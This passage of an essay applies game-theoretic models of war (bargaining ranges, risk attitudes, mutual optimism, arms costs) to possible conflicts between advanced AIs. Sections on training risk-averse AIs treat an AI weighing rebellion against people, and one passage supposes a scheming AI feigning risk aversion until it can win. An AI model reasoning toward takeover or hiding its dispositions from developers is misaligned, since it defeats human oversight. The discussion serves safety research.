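| Hidden costs of war | Not in every bargaining procedure | Proof, or an arbitrator that both sides agree to use |
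| Hidden strength | Only if the sides commit before learning their own strength | Proof, or a large enough outside subsidy |
| Incompatible commitments | No, and binding promises can cause it | Agreeing on one demand in advance |

Miscoordination is the hardest to fit into Powell's scheme. Fearon suggested to him that it might be another rational explanation of war, since two states can be stuck in an equilibrium where they fight even though a peaceful one exists. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless someone can say why the states would end up in the worse equilibrium, and Clifton also doubts that capable agents would. But this objection doesn't apply to incompatible commitments, because agents whose demands clash are not in equilibrium.

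This problem can arise even with the binding lottery. A 60 percent chance for A is the obvious choice for the holy site, but both sides would prefer a lottery giving A any chance between 48 and 68 percent to a war. Suppose A binds itself to fight unless it gets a 65 percent chance, and B binds itself to fight unless A accepts 50 percent. Either lottery would have been better for both sides than war, but they fight because neither can back down.

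## Risk attitudes and whether a settlement exists

The basic model assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, and a binding lottery also helps when that assumption fails. Fearon thought the assumption was safe for most leaders, though he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. An AI's attitude to risk depends largely on how its developers trained it, so we can't infer it from a judgment about human leaders.

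### One war, three attitudes to risk

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a war for the whole stake. Total victory has a utility of 1, total defeat has a utility of 0, and fighting lowers each side's utility by 0.1. The expected utility of war is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for each side, whatever its attitude to risk. That attitude determines how large a guaranteed share must be to give that side the same utility.

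If an agent's expected utility from fighting is 0.4, where winning the whole stake is worth 1, then a resource-linear agent, which values a share x at x, will settle for 0.4 of the stake. A risk-averse agent might value x at √x, which makes half of the stake worth 0.71. It will settle for 0.16, since √0.16 = 0.4. A risk-seeking agent might value x at x², which makes half of the stake worth only 0.25. It needs about 0.63 of the stake before it will give up its chance of winning everything.

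| A values x at | B values x at | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | √x | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| √x | x | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.60 |
| √x | x² | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| x | x | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| x | x² | 0.40 | 0.63 | none |
| x² | x² | 0.63 | 0.63 | none |

Two agents with utility x² together demand 1.26 of a stake worth 1, so no certain split satisfies both. An x² agent can still settle with a √x agent, which would give up most of the stake to avoid the gamble. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares this to insurance. The risk of a single claim barely matters to an insurance company, but its customers dislike risk, so both can gain from a policy.

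Mild risk-seeking doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. Two agents that valued x at x^1.3 would still accept an even split, worth about 0.41 to each. Two agents that valued x at x^2 would also accept an even split if the war cost each of them more than 0.25.

Fearon notes that risk attitudes also depend on the units used to measure the stake. Tomasik imagines an agent that builds happy brains and thinks that a brain's value grows with the square of its size. Such an agent would value half of all matter at a quarter of the whole, so it would prefer a 50 percent chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks agents like this are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

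### Why AIs might be resource-linear

Most human leaders probably resemble the √x agent more than the other two. A leader already has an office and a country to lose, and gaining a second country would rarely make up for losing the first. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might have no such limit, because the billionth ton of steel makes as many paperclips as the first. An AI with a less strange goal, such as having as many happy people as possible, could also value each additional star equally, since each could support roughly the same number of people.

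*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving AIs will tend to express their goals as utility functions and to acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. The argument doesn't show that they will value the last unit of resources as much as the first. Whether they do matters in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010), where an AI's willingness to attack depends on how it values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one. An AI that wants much more than it could get by cooperating has a strong reason to attack. Shulman therefore suggests building AIs that people could satisfy with few resources.

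Some AIs might have such modest demands without being designed to. Tomasik points out that an agent that wants to live forever may need only a few copies of itself, and that anyone who wants humanity to survive needs very little of the universe. Even an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might hope that undiscovered physics would let it make far more of them than ordinary matter allows. It would then mainly want enough resources to run experiments in search of that physics, because more would add little to its chances of finding it.

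### How narrow the range can be

For two agents that value resources linearly, the width of the bargaining range equals their combined costs of war. If the stake grows and those costs don't, the range becomes a tiny fraction of the stake.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for a galaxy of 100 billion stars with even odds of winning a war, and that war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 stars. Both would rather accept any division that gave A between 49,999,999,990 and 50,000,000,010 stars than fight. That range is 20 stars wide, or one five-billionth of the galaxy.

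This could happen if AIs fought on Earth, before either had expanded into space, over who would control everything beyond it. The war might ruin the planet while the winner lost almost nothing compared with what it gained. Clifton distinguishes conflict that harms the AIs from conflict that harms people, and the two differ most in this case.

The costs don't have to be so small. Goldstein and Powell both assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the stake, so the range stays the same proportion of the stake as the stake grows. Their assumption is more plausible if the war spreads across the whole territory, or if the loser can destroy what it is about to lose. It is less plausible for a quick strike that decides who gets to expand.

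AIs that want different things have another reason to settle. Tomasik describes a contest between an AI that makes paperclips and needs planets for their iron and carbon, and a faction that runs simulations of happy minds and needs stars for energy. Suppose the planets provide 80 percent of the galaxy's value to the paperclip maker and the stars 20 percent, with these proportions reversed for its rival. If the paperclip maker took all the planets and its rival took all the stars, each would get 80 percent of the value it places on the galaxy. An even chance of winning everything is worth only 50 percent, so both would prefer the trade even if war cost nothing.

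Without such differences or any cost of war, linear agents gain nothing from a settlement. Tomasik notes that two linear agents with incompatible goals would be indifferent between a certain split of two-thirds and one-third and a war they would win with those probabilities.

### A narrow range and hidden strength

A narrow bargaining range is enough for peace if both sides know exactly where it is, but private information about strength makes it much harder to find.

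Suppose B has either a 55 percent or a 45 percent chance of winning. B knows which, and A considers the two equally likely. Both sides are resource-linear, and A makes a single offer. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong B will accept 0.45 and a weak B will accept 0.35. A can offer 0.45, which either kind of B will accept, and keep 0.55. If A offers 0.35 instead, it gets 0.65 from a weak B, but a strong B fights and leaves A with 0.35, for an average of 0.5. A therefore offers 0.45, and there is no war.

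If war costs each side only 0.001, a strong B wants at least 0.549, so the safe offer leaves A with 0.451. The risky offer is still worth 0.5 on average, so A makes it and goes to war half the time. The uncertainty about B's strength hasn't changed, but the cost of war is now too small to make the safe offer better for A.

Under Fey and Ramsay's condition, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace here unless the combined cost of war is at least 0.05, the amount by which a strong B's chance of victory exceeds the average. With a combined cost of 0.002, even a difference of half a percentage point would make that guarantee impossible.

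Hidden costs don't cause the same trouble. In the earlier example of Fearon's general model, the chance of war stays at 37.5 percent if both sides' costs are a hundred times smaller, because A then has less to lose from a war but also less to gain by demanding more. So a narrow range is dangerous mainly when the sides are unsure about each other's strength.

Risk attitudes affect how A bargains as well as which bargains exist. In the example where B may be resolute or reluctant, A had linear utility and demanded 0.8, accepting an even chance of war. With utility √x, A would demand 0.55, because its expected utility is 0.74 from that demand and 0.65 from demanding 0.8. Clifton points out that risk-seeking agents, by contrast, are more willing to risk the losses of a conflict.

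### A lottery at the odds of war

The two x² agents have no guaranteed split that both prefer to war, but they can still settle by lottery. Powell observes that even risk-seeking sides would rather draw lots at the odds of war than fight. Here the draw is worth 0.5 to each agent, and war only 0.4.

A lottery that gives A the whole stake with probability q is worth q to A, because total victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. A prefers it to war if q is above 0.4, and B prefers it if q is below 0.6. The range of acceptable q is therefore 0.2 wide for all six pairs in the table. Risk-averse agents prefer a guaranteed share to a lottery, but they prefer either to war.

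Risk-seeking preferences rule out a settlement only when the agents can't commit to honoring the result of a lottery. This makes the commitment problem worse for risk-seeking agents than for others. After an even split, an agent with linear utility holds 0.5 and would get only 0.4 by attacking, so it keeps the deal without any promise if its odds of winning a war stay the same. After a lottery, the loser holds nothing and would also get 0.4 by attacking, so the agents that most need a lottery also need a way to enforce its result.

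This favors the view that advanced AIs would settle, as long as they can make binding promises and prove their strength. Until they can, much depends on their attitudes to risk.

### How current models respond to risk

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of recent language models. In its basic test, a model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral model starts choosing the guaranteed amount at about 10 tokens, and a risk-averse one does so at a lower amount.

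OpenAI's models moved toward neutrality over successive generations. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as neutral because the certain amounts went up in whole tokens. Most of the other recent models were close to neutral. Among nine models playing for themselves, only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick clearly preferred the gamble, with a certainty equivalent of 10.44. If we model its utility as a power of x, the exponent is about 1.07, and two such agents in the worked comparison could still agree on any share between 0.42 and 0.58.

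Larger sums made the leading models more cautious. Each gamble gave the model an even chance of getting half the average payoff or one and a half times the average, and the averages ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about 8 percent less than the average to avoid the gamble. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would accept about 15 percent less, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 percent less. An agent with utility √x would accept about 7 percent less, so at these stakes GPT-5.6 Sol was about as cautious as that agent and the other three were more cautious. Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

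These results suggest that the models would have a bargaining range if they valued territory the way they value money, but they may value it differently. Claude Opus 5 preferred making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review to an even chance of making 80 or 10, and explained that it didn't regard autonomy as something to maximize. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the averages and chose the gamble over a certain 34.

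Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models look risk-neutral because they treat the questions as arithmetic. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the options together, both of which make the average easier to calculate. A model that calculates averages in a quiz might not do so in a real dispute.

The tests also leave out much of what matters for war. They used only even odds, the payoffs were hypothetical, and they didn't separate a dislike of risk from a declining use for additional money. Claude Opus 5, the most cautious of the leading models, was also the least consistent. Its answers to the same question varied about ten times as much as those of any other leading model. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable, but its own figures show the reverse.)

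### Training AIs to dislike risk

Developers might be able to shape an AI's attitude to risk instead of accepting whatever training produces. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman proposed giving advanced AIs risk-averse preferences, and Thornley and MacAskill have since worked out a version in detail.

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal is for an AI deciding whether to rebel against people. If the AI values resources linearly and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to make it cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill would instead train it to value wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). This is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. The value never rises above 1, however much the AI wins.

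A rebellion with an even chance of success is then worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x is above about $393. If the AI were certain of being paid, $70 would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to two AIs. Each would prefer peace even if it got only a tiny part of the stake, so nearly every division would lie in the bargaining range. They could also settle with less trust in each other. In the worked comparison, if an agent would get nothing when its rival broke the deal, a linear agent would accept an even split only if it thought the rival was at least 80 percent likely to honor it. A √x agent would need to be only 57 percent sure.

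But risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining. The Nash bargaining solution gives an agent with utility √x only 0.36 of the stake against an equally strong rival with linear utility. A government or company might not want a risk-averse AI to negotiate on its behalf. If developers trained their AIs mainly to win such negotiations, that training could remove the risk aversion.

An AI can also be too risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal for a 99 percent chance of $10. Their preferred AI would cooperate, but a much more risk-averse one would steal. An AI that was nearly certain to win would still fight, because no promise could be more reliable than its victory.

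They think an intelligent AI would have little reason to abandon such odd preferences, because nobody could exploit them by offering it a series of bad trades. An agent with another kind of risk aversion that faced the same gamble many times might decide to take it every time, but an AI with these preferences wouldn't.

A harder problem is that developers can't train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope its caution carried over to enormous ones. Thornley and MacAskill cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over to astronomically high ones, though imperfectly. A scheming AI could also pretend to be risk-averse until it had a chance to win.

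In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make that caution more general. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. They trained the models on open-ended decisions and left out the kind of multiple-choice gambles used in the main test.

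The method worked better on the Gemma models than on the Qwen models in that test. When the decision came in a different format, such as inside a larger task, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time. Qwen models trained directly on the multiple-choice gambles did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. With the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question near the point where it should have been indifferent.

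All four models also became more likely to choose smaller rewards that came sooner, which Dhoot and colleagues describe as the largest consistent side effect. In Spaniel and colleagues' model of stalling, an impatient side may fight to keep what it holds for a little longer. Training that widened the bargaining range might therefore create a different reason to fight.

### What to measure next

An AI's choices between sums of money don't show whether it would value half a galaxy half as much as a whole one, or nearly as much. A better experiment would use a resource that the AI can spend on its task, such as computing time, and let two agents either divide it or fight for it. Researchers could raise the stake in steps and record the smallest certain share that each agent would accept at various odds of winning, including very long ones. An agent whose share kept falling as the stake grew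 would be risk-averse about resources, while one whose share stayed level would be resource-linear, and the width of the bargaining range would then depend on the cost of fighting.

The experimenters could then offer the same agents a choice between fighting and a lottery with the same odds, and enforce the lottery's result. An agent that refused every certain share but accepted the lottery would be risk-seeking in the way the theory describes. An agent that refused both would be fighting for some other reason, such as spite or a mistaken belief that it was sure to win.

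## Disagreement about who would win

A lottery that gives each side its odds of winning the war can replace the war only if both sides agree on those odds. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, B thinks it has a 0.7 chance, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. A then wants at least 0.7 of the stake and B wants at least 0.6. These demands add up to 1.3 times the stake, so no division or lottery satisfies both.

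In general, if A gives itself a chance pA of winning and B gives itself a chance pB, the bargaining range between two resource-linear sides disappears when pA + pB is greater than 1 + cA + cB. The two chances add up to 1 when the sides agree, so the excess over 1 measures their disagreement. They can still settle if the disagreement is smaller than the combined cost of war, cA + cB. Here the disagreement is 0.5 and the combined cost is 0.2.

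Political scientists call this mutual optimism, although one side may expect to lose. If A gave itself a 0.9 chance of winning and B gave itself 0.4, the range would still disappear. Pessimism widens the range. If each side gave itself only 0.4, each would accept 0.3, and the range would be twice as wide as when they agree about the odds.

The smaller the losses from a war would be, the less disagreement it takes to cause one. If the two AIs competing for a galaxy would each lose 10 stars by fighting, a disagreement of more than one part in five billion about their chances of winning would be enough.

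The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon gives the example of 1904, when Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan and the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance of winning.

### Why rational rivals should not keep disagreeing

Two sides might disagree about the odds for several reasons. Leaders may believe their own propaganda about the courage of their soldiers. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Or each side may know something the other doesn't.

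Fearon argues that only private information can explain disagreement about who would win if both sides are fully rational. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. On this view, if analysts with the same facts disagree, the problem must be too complex for at least one of them to reason through fully. Fearon finds this plausible but classes it as bounded rationality.

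Private information can't explain a disagreement that persists after open discussion. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if rational agents have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2005) gives an example of how rational sides can disagree before they talk. There are six equally likely situations, and side A would win a war only in situations 1 and 2. Each side's intelligence narrows down the possibilities differently.

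| Side | Situations it can't tell apart | Chance it gives A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 and 6 | 1/2 |
| A | 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2, 5 and 6 | 1/3 |
| B | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the true situation is 2. A thinks its chance of winning is 1/2, while B thinks its own chance is 2/3. These estimates add up to 7/6, so there is no bargaining range if the combined cost of war is less than 1/6, even though both sides began with the same prior and neither has made a mistake.

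Suppose the two sides now state their estimates honestly. A would say "1/2" only in situations 2 and 6, so B can rule out situation 5 and raise its estimate of A's chance to 1/2. The sides now agree, and the bargaining range reopens. They still don't know the whole truth, since A would certainly win in situation 2, but they don't need to know it to reach a bargain.

Rivals in a real dispute would have reasons to lie about how likely they think they are to win. If they share a prior, their disagreement can therefore last only if something prevents them from proving what they know.

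### Fighting without a common prior

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, model war as a random walk, in which chance moves the sides step by step toward one side's victory while the two nations bargain. The nations start with different priors about which of them would eventually win, and this difference is one of the basic causes of war in the model.

In their comment on this model, Fey and Ramsay object that it gives up the common prior for no good reason. Two countries with a common prior can see a new weapon used in someone else's war and draw different conclusions about their own chances, because each also has other information. Their estimates can even differ more after both learn the same fact. In the six-situation example, if both sides learned that situation 6 was impossible, A would become certain of victory, while B would raise its estimate of A's chance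 only to 1/2.

In these examples, the disagreement ends once the sides honestly compare estimates. The objection therefore doesn't cover the hardest case, in which the sides still disagree after comparing, as nations can in Smith and Stam's model.

Fey and Ramsay's other objection is stronger. They ask where different priors could come from if education, culture and experience all count as information. They say that without an answer, explaining a war by different priors is like saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) reply in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their approach is useful for studying how rational rivals who disagree might settle during a war.

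### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that two sides with a common prior would not both stay optimistic for long enough to start fighting, and illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody pays anything.

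Alice might expect to gain on average with a 4, but Bob will not play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should he. A 5 can then at best tie too, so both should refuse with a 5. They would then play only if both rolled a 6, and since that game always ends in a tie that costs each of them the fee, they never play.

In Fey and Ramsay's model, war happens only if both sides choose it, and either side can choose a settlement instead. Suppose both sides, A and B, chose war in some set of situations. Averaged over that set, A's chance of victory would have to be at least its settlement share plus its cost of war, cA, and B's chance would have to be at least its own share plus its own cost, cB. The two chances add up to 1, as do the two shares, so adding the conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB, which is impossible if war costs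 anything.

The theorem still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as when leaders sometimes overlook bad news or fail to draw conclusions from a signal that never came. But it can fail if a side makes a more selective mistake. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, a country can rule out some of the situations in which it would lose, but never the one in which it would win. In a situation where it is certain to lose, it gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning while its rival gives itself 57 percent, and they can go to war if war would do little enough damage.

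The theorem may also fail if the sides have different priors. Fey and Ramsay show that a game between rational players with different priors is mathematically equivalent to one between players who share a prior but process information imperfectly. Both descriptions can therefore predict the same behavior for two AIs that disagree.

### Who can start the war

The most important assumption in the theorem may be that either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, argue that this assumption prevents war in the model, whatever the sides believe. They give a case in which both sides know everything, each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost each a quarter of the stake. War is therefore worth 0.25 of the stake to each. If the settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, B would rather fight. But in the model A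 chooses to negotiate and B has to accept 0.2, whereas in a real crisis B could attack.

Slantchev and Tarar return to the standard model of a single offer. In the earlier example of hidden strength, B wins 80 percent of the time if it is strong and 20 percent if it is weak. A makes a low offer if it thinks B is less than 75 percent likely to be strong, and a strong B rejects that offer. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic if it is confident enough to make the low offer, and B optimistic if it is strong. With these definitions, war happens exactly when both are optimistic.

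Fey and Ramsay anticipated this kind of example. Once B rejects the offer, A knows that B is strong and would rather make a better offer than fight, so A is no longer optimistic when the war begins. In their view, the war happens only because the model doesn't allow A another offer.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that A can stay optimistic if B has more than two possible levels of strength. Suppose B's chance of victory is 25, 50 or 75 percent, each equally likely, and war costs each side 0.1. A first offers 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B rejects it, A would offer 0.4, even though the strongest B would accept no less than 0.65. Slantchev and Tarar also point out that if A could always postpone war by making another offer, it would never have to concede anything.

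Their result depends on how they define optimism. Suppose A thinks B is 70 percent likely to be strong. A then gives itself a 38 percent chance of winning and a strong B gives itself 80 percent. These add up to 1.18, and the excess of 0.18 is less than the combined cost of war, 0.2, so both would prefer some divisions to war. But A still makes the low offer, because it is worth 0.34 to A on average, compared with 0.3 for the safe offer. War can therefore happen even when the disagreement is too small to close the bargaining range. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue more generally that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one.

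Two AIs that could attack without each other's consent would be in Slantchev and Tarar's setting, where the reasoning from the dice game offers little protection against war. A's optimism could lead it to make a risky offer that results in war, as it does between states, unless B could prove its strength first.

### Would AI agents share a prior?

Fey and Ramsay's question about where different priors come from is easier to answer for AIs than for states. An AI's starting beliefs come from its training, and its developers can keep a record of the data, the training method and the random numbers that set the network's initial state. Two AIs could inspect each other's records. If their beliefs differed because they had trained on different data, they could share that data.

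Differences in priors can also come from random numbers. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson considers agents that can reason about how they came to have their priors. Such an agent can consistently keep a prior that differs from another's only if it believes that its own prior would have been different only if the facts had been, while the other agent's prior varied for reasons unrelated to the facts. An AI that traced its optimism to a random number could hardly believe that its own prior depended on the facts in this way. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

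His argument applies to consistent agents, and training may not produce them. Developers might also make an AI optimistic on purpose. Suppose the true odds are even and war would cost each side 0.1, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's developer trains it to believe sincerely that it has a 65 percent chance of winning, A will accept nothing below 0.55, and the range shrinks to 0.55 to 0.6, which favors A. If B's developer does the same, the two AIs' demands add up to 1.1 and they fight. Their sincere beliefs would have the same effect as incompatible commitments. Inspecting the records would reveal what the developers had done, but it would prevent the war only if at least one AI then lowered its estimate.

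AIs that do share a prior may still lack the time or computing power to reach agreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied this problem in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). He proved that two honest agents with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. This number doesn't depend on how much each agent knows.

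To keep a bargaining range open, the AIs only need to agree to within the combined cost of war. If that cost is 0.2 of the stake, 1/ε² is 25. If it is 0.002, 1/ε² is 250,000, which is still a short conversation for two computers. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

Aaronson also gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but the computation takes much longer than the communication. Its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is more than 15,000 even when ε is 0.2. The theorem also assumes that the agents are honest. It therefore doesn't show that real AIs could reach agreement quickly, though they might find practical shortcuts for the computation.

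### Betting instead of fighting

Agents that disagree about who would win a war can still avoid it by betting on a simulated one. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts its own at 0.7, and they agree to give the whole stake to the winner of a simulation. If both expect the simulation to go as a real war would, it is worth 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B. A real war is worth only 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B because of the losses from fighting, so both prefer the simulation despite their disagreement. Such an agreement is a contingent contract, one whose terms depend on an event that hasn't happened yet.

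Bets are harder to arrange between rational agents who share a prior, because anyone who offers a bet reveals something about what they know, as in the dice game. Fey and Ramsay build on economists' "no-trade" theorems, which show that when agents share a prior, it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a risky trade. Agents with different priors don't face this problem, because each can know everything the other knows and still expect to win.

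Betting on the simulation is also better than war for both A and B, even if their disagreement comes only from private information. Slantchev and Tarar note that a trader who refuses a trade keeps what he has, but a state can't simply decline a war, so A and B are choosing between the bet and something worse. But the simulation has to include each side's real weapons and plans, which neither will want to show the other. They would need something like the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

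Like a lottery, the simulation works only if the loser accepts the result. If B loses but still thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning a real war, fighting is worth 0.2 to B, so B attacks.

The sides can reduce the temptation by giving the loser part of the stake. Suppose the winner of the simulation gets 0.85 of the stake and the loser gets 0.15. The contract is then worth 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71 to A and 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64 to B, which is still better than war for both. After the simulation, the loser gains by attacking only if it believes it has more than a 25 percent chance of winning a war, and the winner only if it believes it has more than a 95 percent chance. The contract therefore needs no enforcement if the simulation convinces both sides that the winner's chance in a real war is between 75 and 95 percent. A single simulation may not convince an agent with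 a strong prior, which would have to commit in advance to honoring the contract.

### A successor whose weights shift

A bet can also be built into a merger. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell ask how an agent should act on behalf of two parties with different goals and different priors. If the parties shared a prior, a theorem of Harsanyi's would imply that an efficient joint agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. When their priors differ, fixed weights are generally inefficient, because each party would trade influence in situations it considers unlikely for influence in situations it expects.

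Critch and Russell prove that an efficient joint agent shifts weight toward the party whose predictions prove better. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party initially assigned to what the agent has since observed. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the joint agent runs a test that A thinks has a 0.8 probability of favoring A, while B thinks the probability is 0.3. If the test favors A, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B, or about 73 and 27 percent of the total. If it favors B, they become 0.1 and 0.35, or about 22 and 78 percent.

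How the successor uses these weights depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its share, the successor divides the stake in proportion to the weights. If each party's utility is linear in its share, the successor gives everything to the party with the larger weight, as in the bet on a simulated war. A then expects to get 0.8 of the stake and B expects 0.7, so both prefer the merger to fighting. No fixed division could satisfy both, because the smallest shares they would accept add up to 1.3 times the stake.

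The party that predicted badly will regret the arrangement. It may try to retrain the successor or take back its resources, and a rival that can foresee this has less reason to join. Each party also has a reason to tamper with the test, since false evidence in its favor would increase its weight. A and B would therefore have to fix their priors in the successor's design, protect its observations from tampering by either party, and give up the power to change it before either finds out whose predictions were right.

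## When peace costs more than war

In Fearon's model, peace is free, but a peace that lasts only as long as the sides keep spending on arms is costly. Most states pay for armies so that nobody can break an agreement at their expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world output.

In 1993, Powell modeled two fully informed states that repeatedly divide their resources between arms and consumption and decide whether to attack. He later pointed out that the cost of arming might be enough to cause a war. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), Coe develops this idea to explain particular wars. He argues that when peace would destroy more than a war would, no division can satisfy both sides, even if neither has private information or expects to grow stronger.

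### The condition for war

Suppose A and B divide a stake worth 1 in every round and value each round at 0.95 times the one before. The whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. To stay at peace, each side must spend 0.02 on arms in every round. Together they spend 0.04 a round, or 0.04 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.8 over the whole future, so peace leaves them 19.2 to share.

A war now would cost each side 0.25, or 0.5 in all. Suppose it would also be decisive, meaning the winner takes the entire stream and never has to arm again. If the odds are even, war is worth 10 − 0.25 = 9.75 to each side. That makes 19.5 for the two sides together, more than the 19.2 that peace can provide. Each side would need 50.75 percent of the stake in every round to match what it expects from war.

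In general, if the two sides together spend a on arms in each round, value each round at δ times the one before, and would lose c between them in a decisive war, no settlement is better than war for both sides when a / (1 − δ) is greater than c. This is true whatever the odds of victory. If A had a 70 percent chance of winning, it would accept no less than 13.75 and B no less than 5.75, which again adds up to 19.5. A lottery wouldn't help, because the winner would still have to arm against the loser. A merger would help, because the two AIs would no longer have to arm against each other.

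Each side expects 9.75 from this war and only 9.6 from an equal split of the armed peace, so both expect to gain by fighting. Coe concludes that sanctions or peacekeepers can leave both sides worse off if they raise the cost of war without lowering the cost of peace. If outsiders raised the cost of this war from 0.5 to 0.9, A and B would keep the peace at a cost of 0.8, which is 0.3 more than the original cost of the war. But this counts only the two sides' losses, and people living where two AIs might fight would have good reason to prefer the armed peace.

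Like arms, sanctions and tribute can make peace expensive. Outsiders may impose sanctions that will end only when one side is gone, which is how Coe explains the revolts in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. A side that has to pay tribute has less reason to produce, and Coe traces the American War of Independence to the colonists' fear that Britain would take more and more from them.

### Patience and decisive wars

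The cost of arming forever depends heavily on how much the sides care about the future. If A and B valued each round at 0.9 times the one before, arming would cost them a total of 0.4, and they would rather arm than fight a war costing 0.5. At 0.92 they are indifferent between the two, and above that they prefer a decisive war. At 0.99, arming would cost 4, eight times as much as the war.

After an indecisive war, the survivors have to keep arming, and Coe counts this later spending as part of the cost of the war. In the example with a discount factor of 0.95, a war that settled nothing would cost 0.5 for the fighting and 0.76 for arms from the next round on, a total of 1.26, compared with 0.8 for peace. Such a war saves the two sides only one round of arms spending, worth 0.04, so it costs more than peace however patient they are.

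Between these extremes, the sides prefer war if it is likely enough to be decisive.

| Value of each round relative to the last | Cost of arming for ever | Chance of a decisive result needed for war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | none is high enough |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 61% |
| 0.97 | 1.33 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 4.00 | 12% |

An AI that expected to exist for millions of years might be very patient, and so might go to war for even a small chance of ending an arms race. In Spaniel and colleagues' model of stalling, by contrast, impatience leads to war.

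The effect of patience disappears if a war does lasting damage. Suppose the war destroyed a tenth of the stake in every later round, as in the earlier example of a shift in power. The war would then cost 2 if each round is worth 0.95 of the last and 10 if each is worth 0.99. Arming would cost 0.8 and 4 respectively, so peace would cost less at any level of patience. Patience makes war more likely only when the damage from war is temporary but spending on arms continues.

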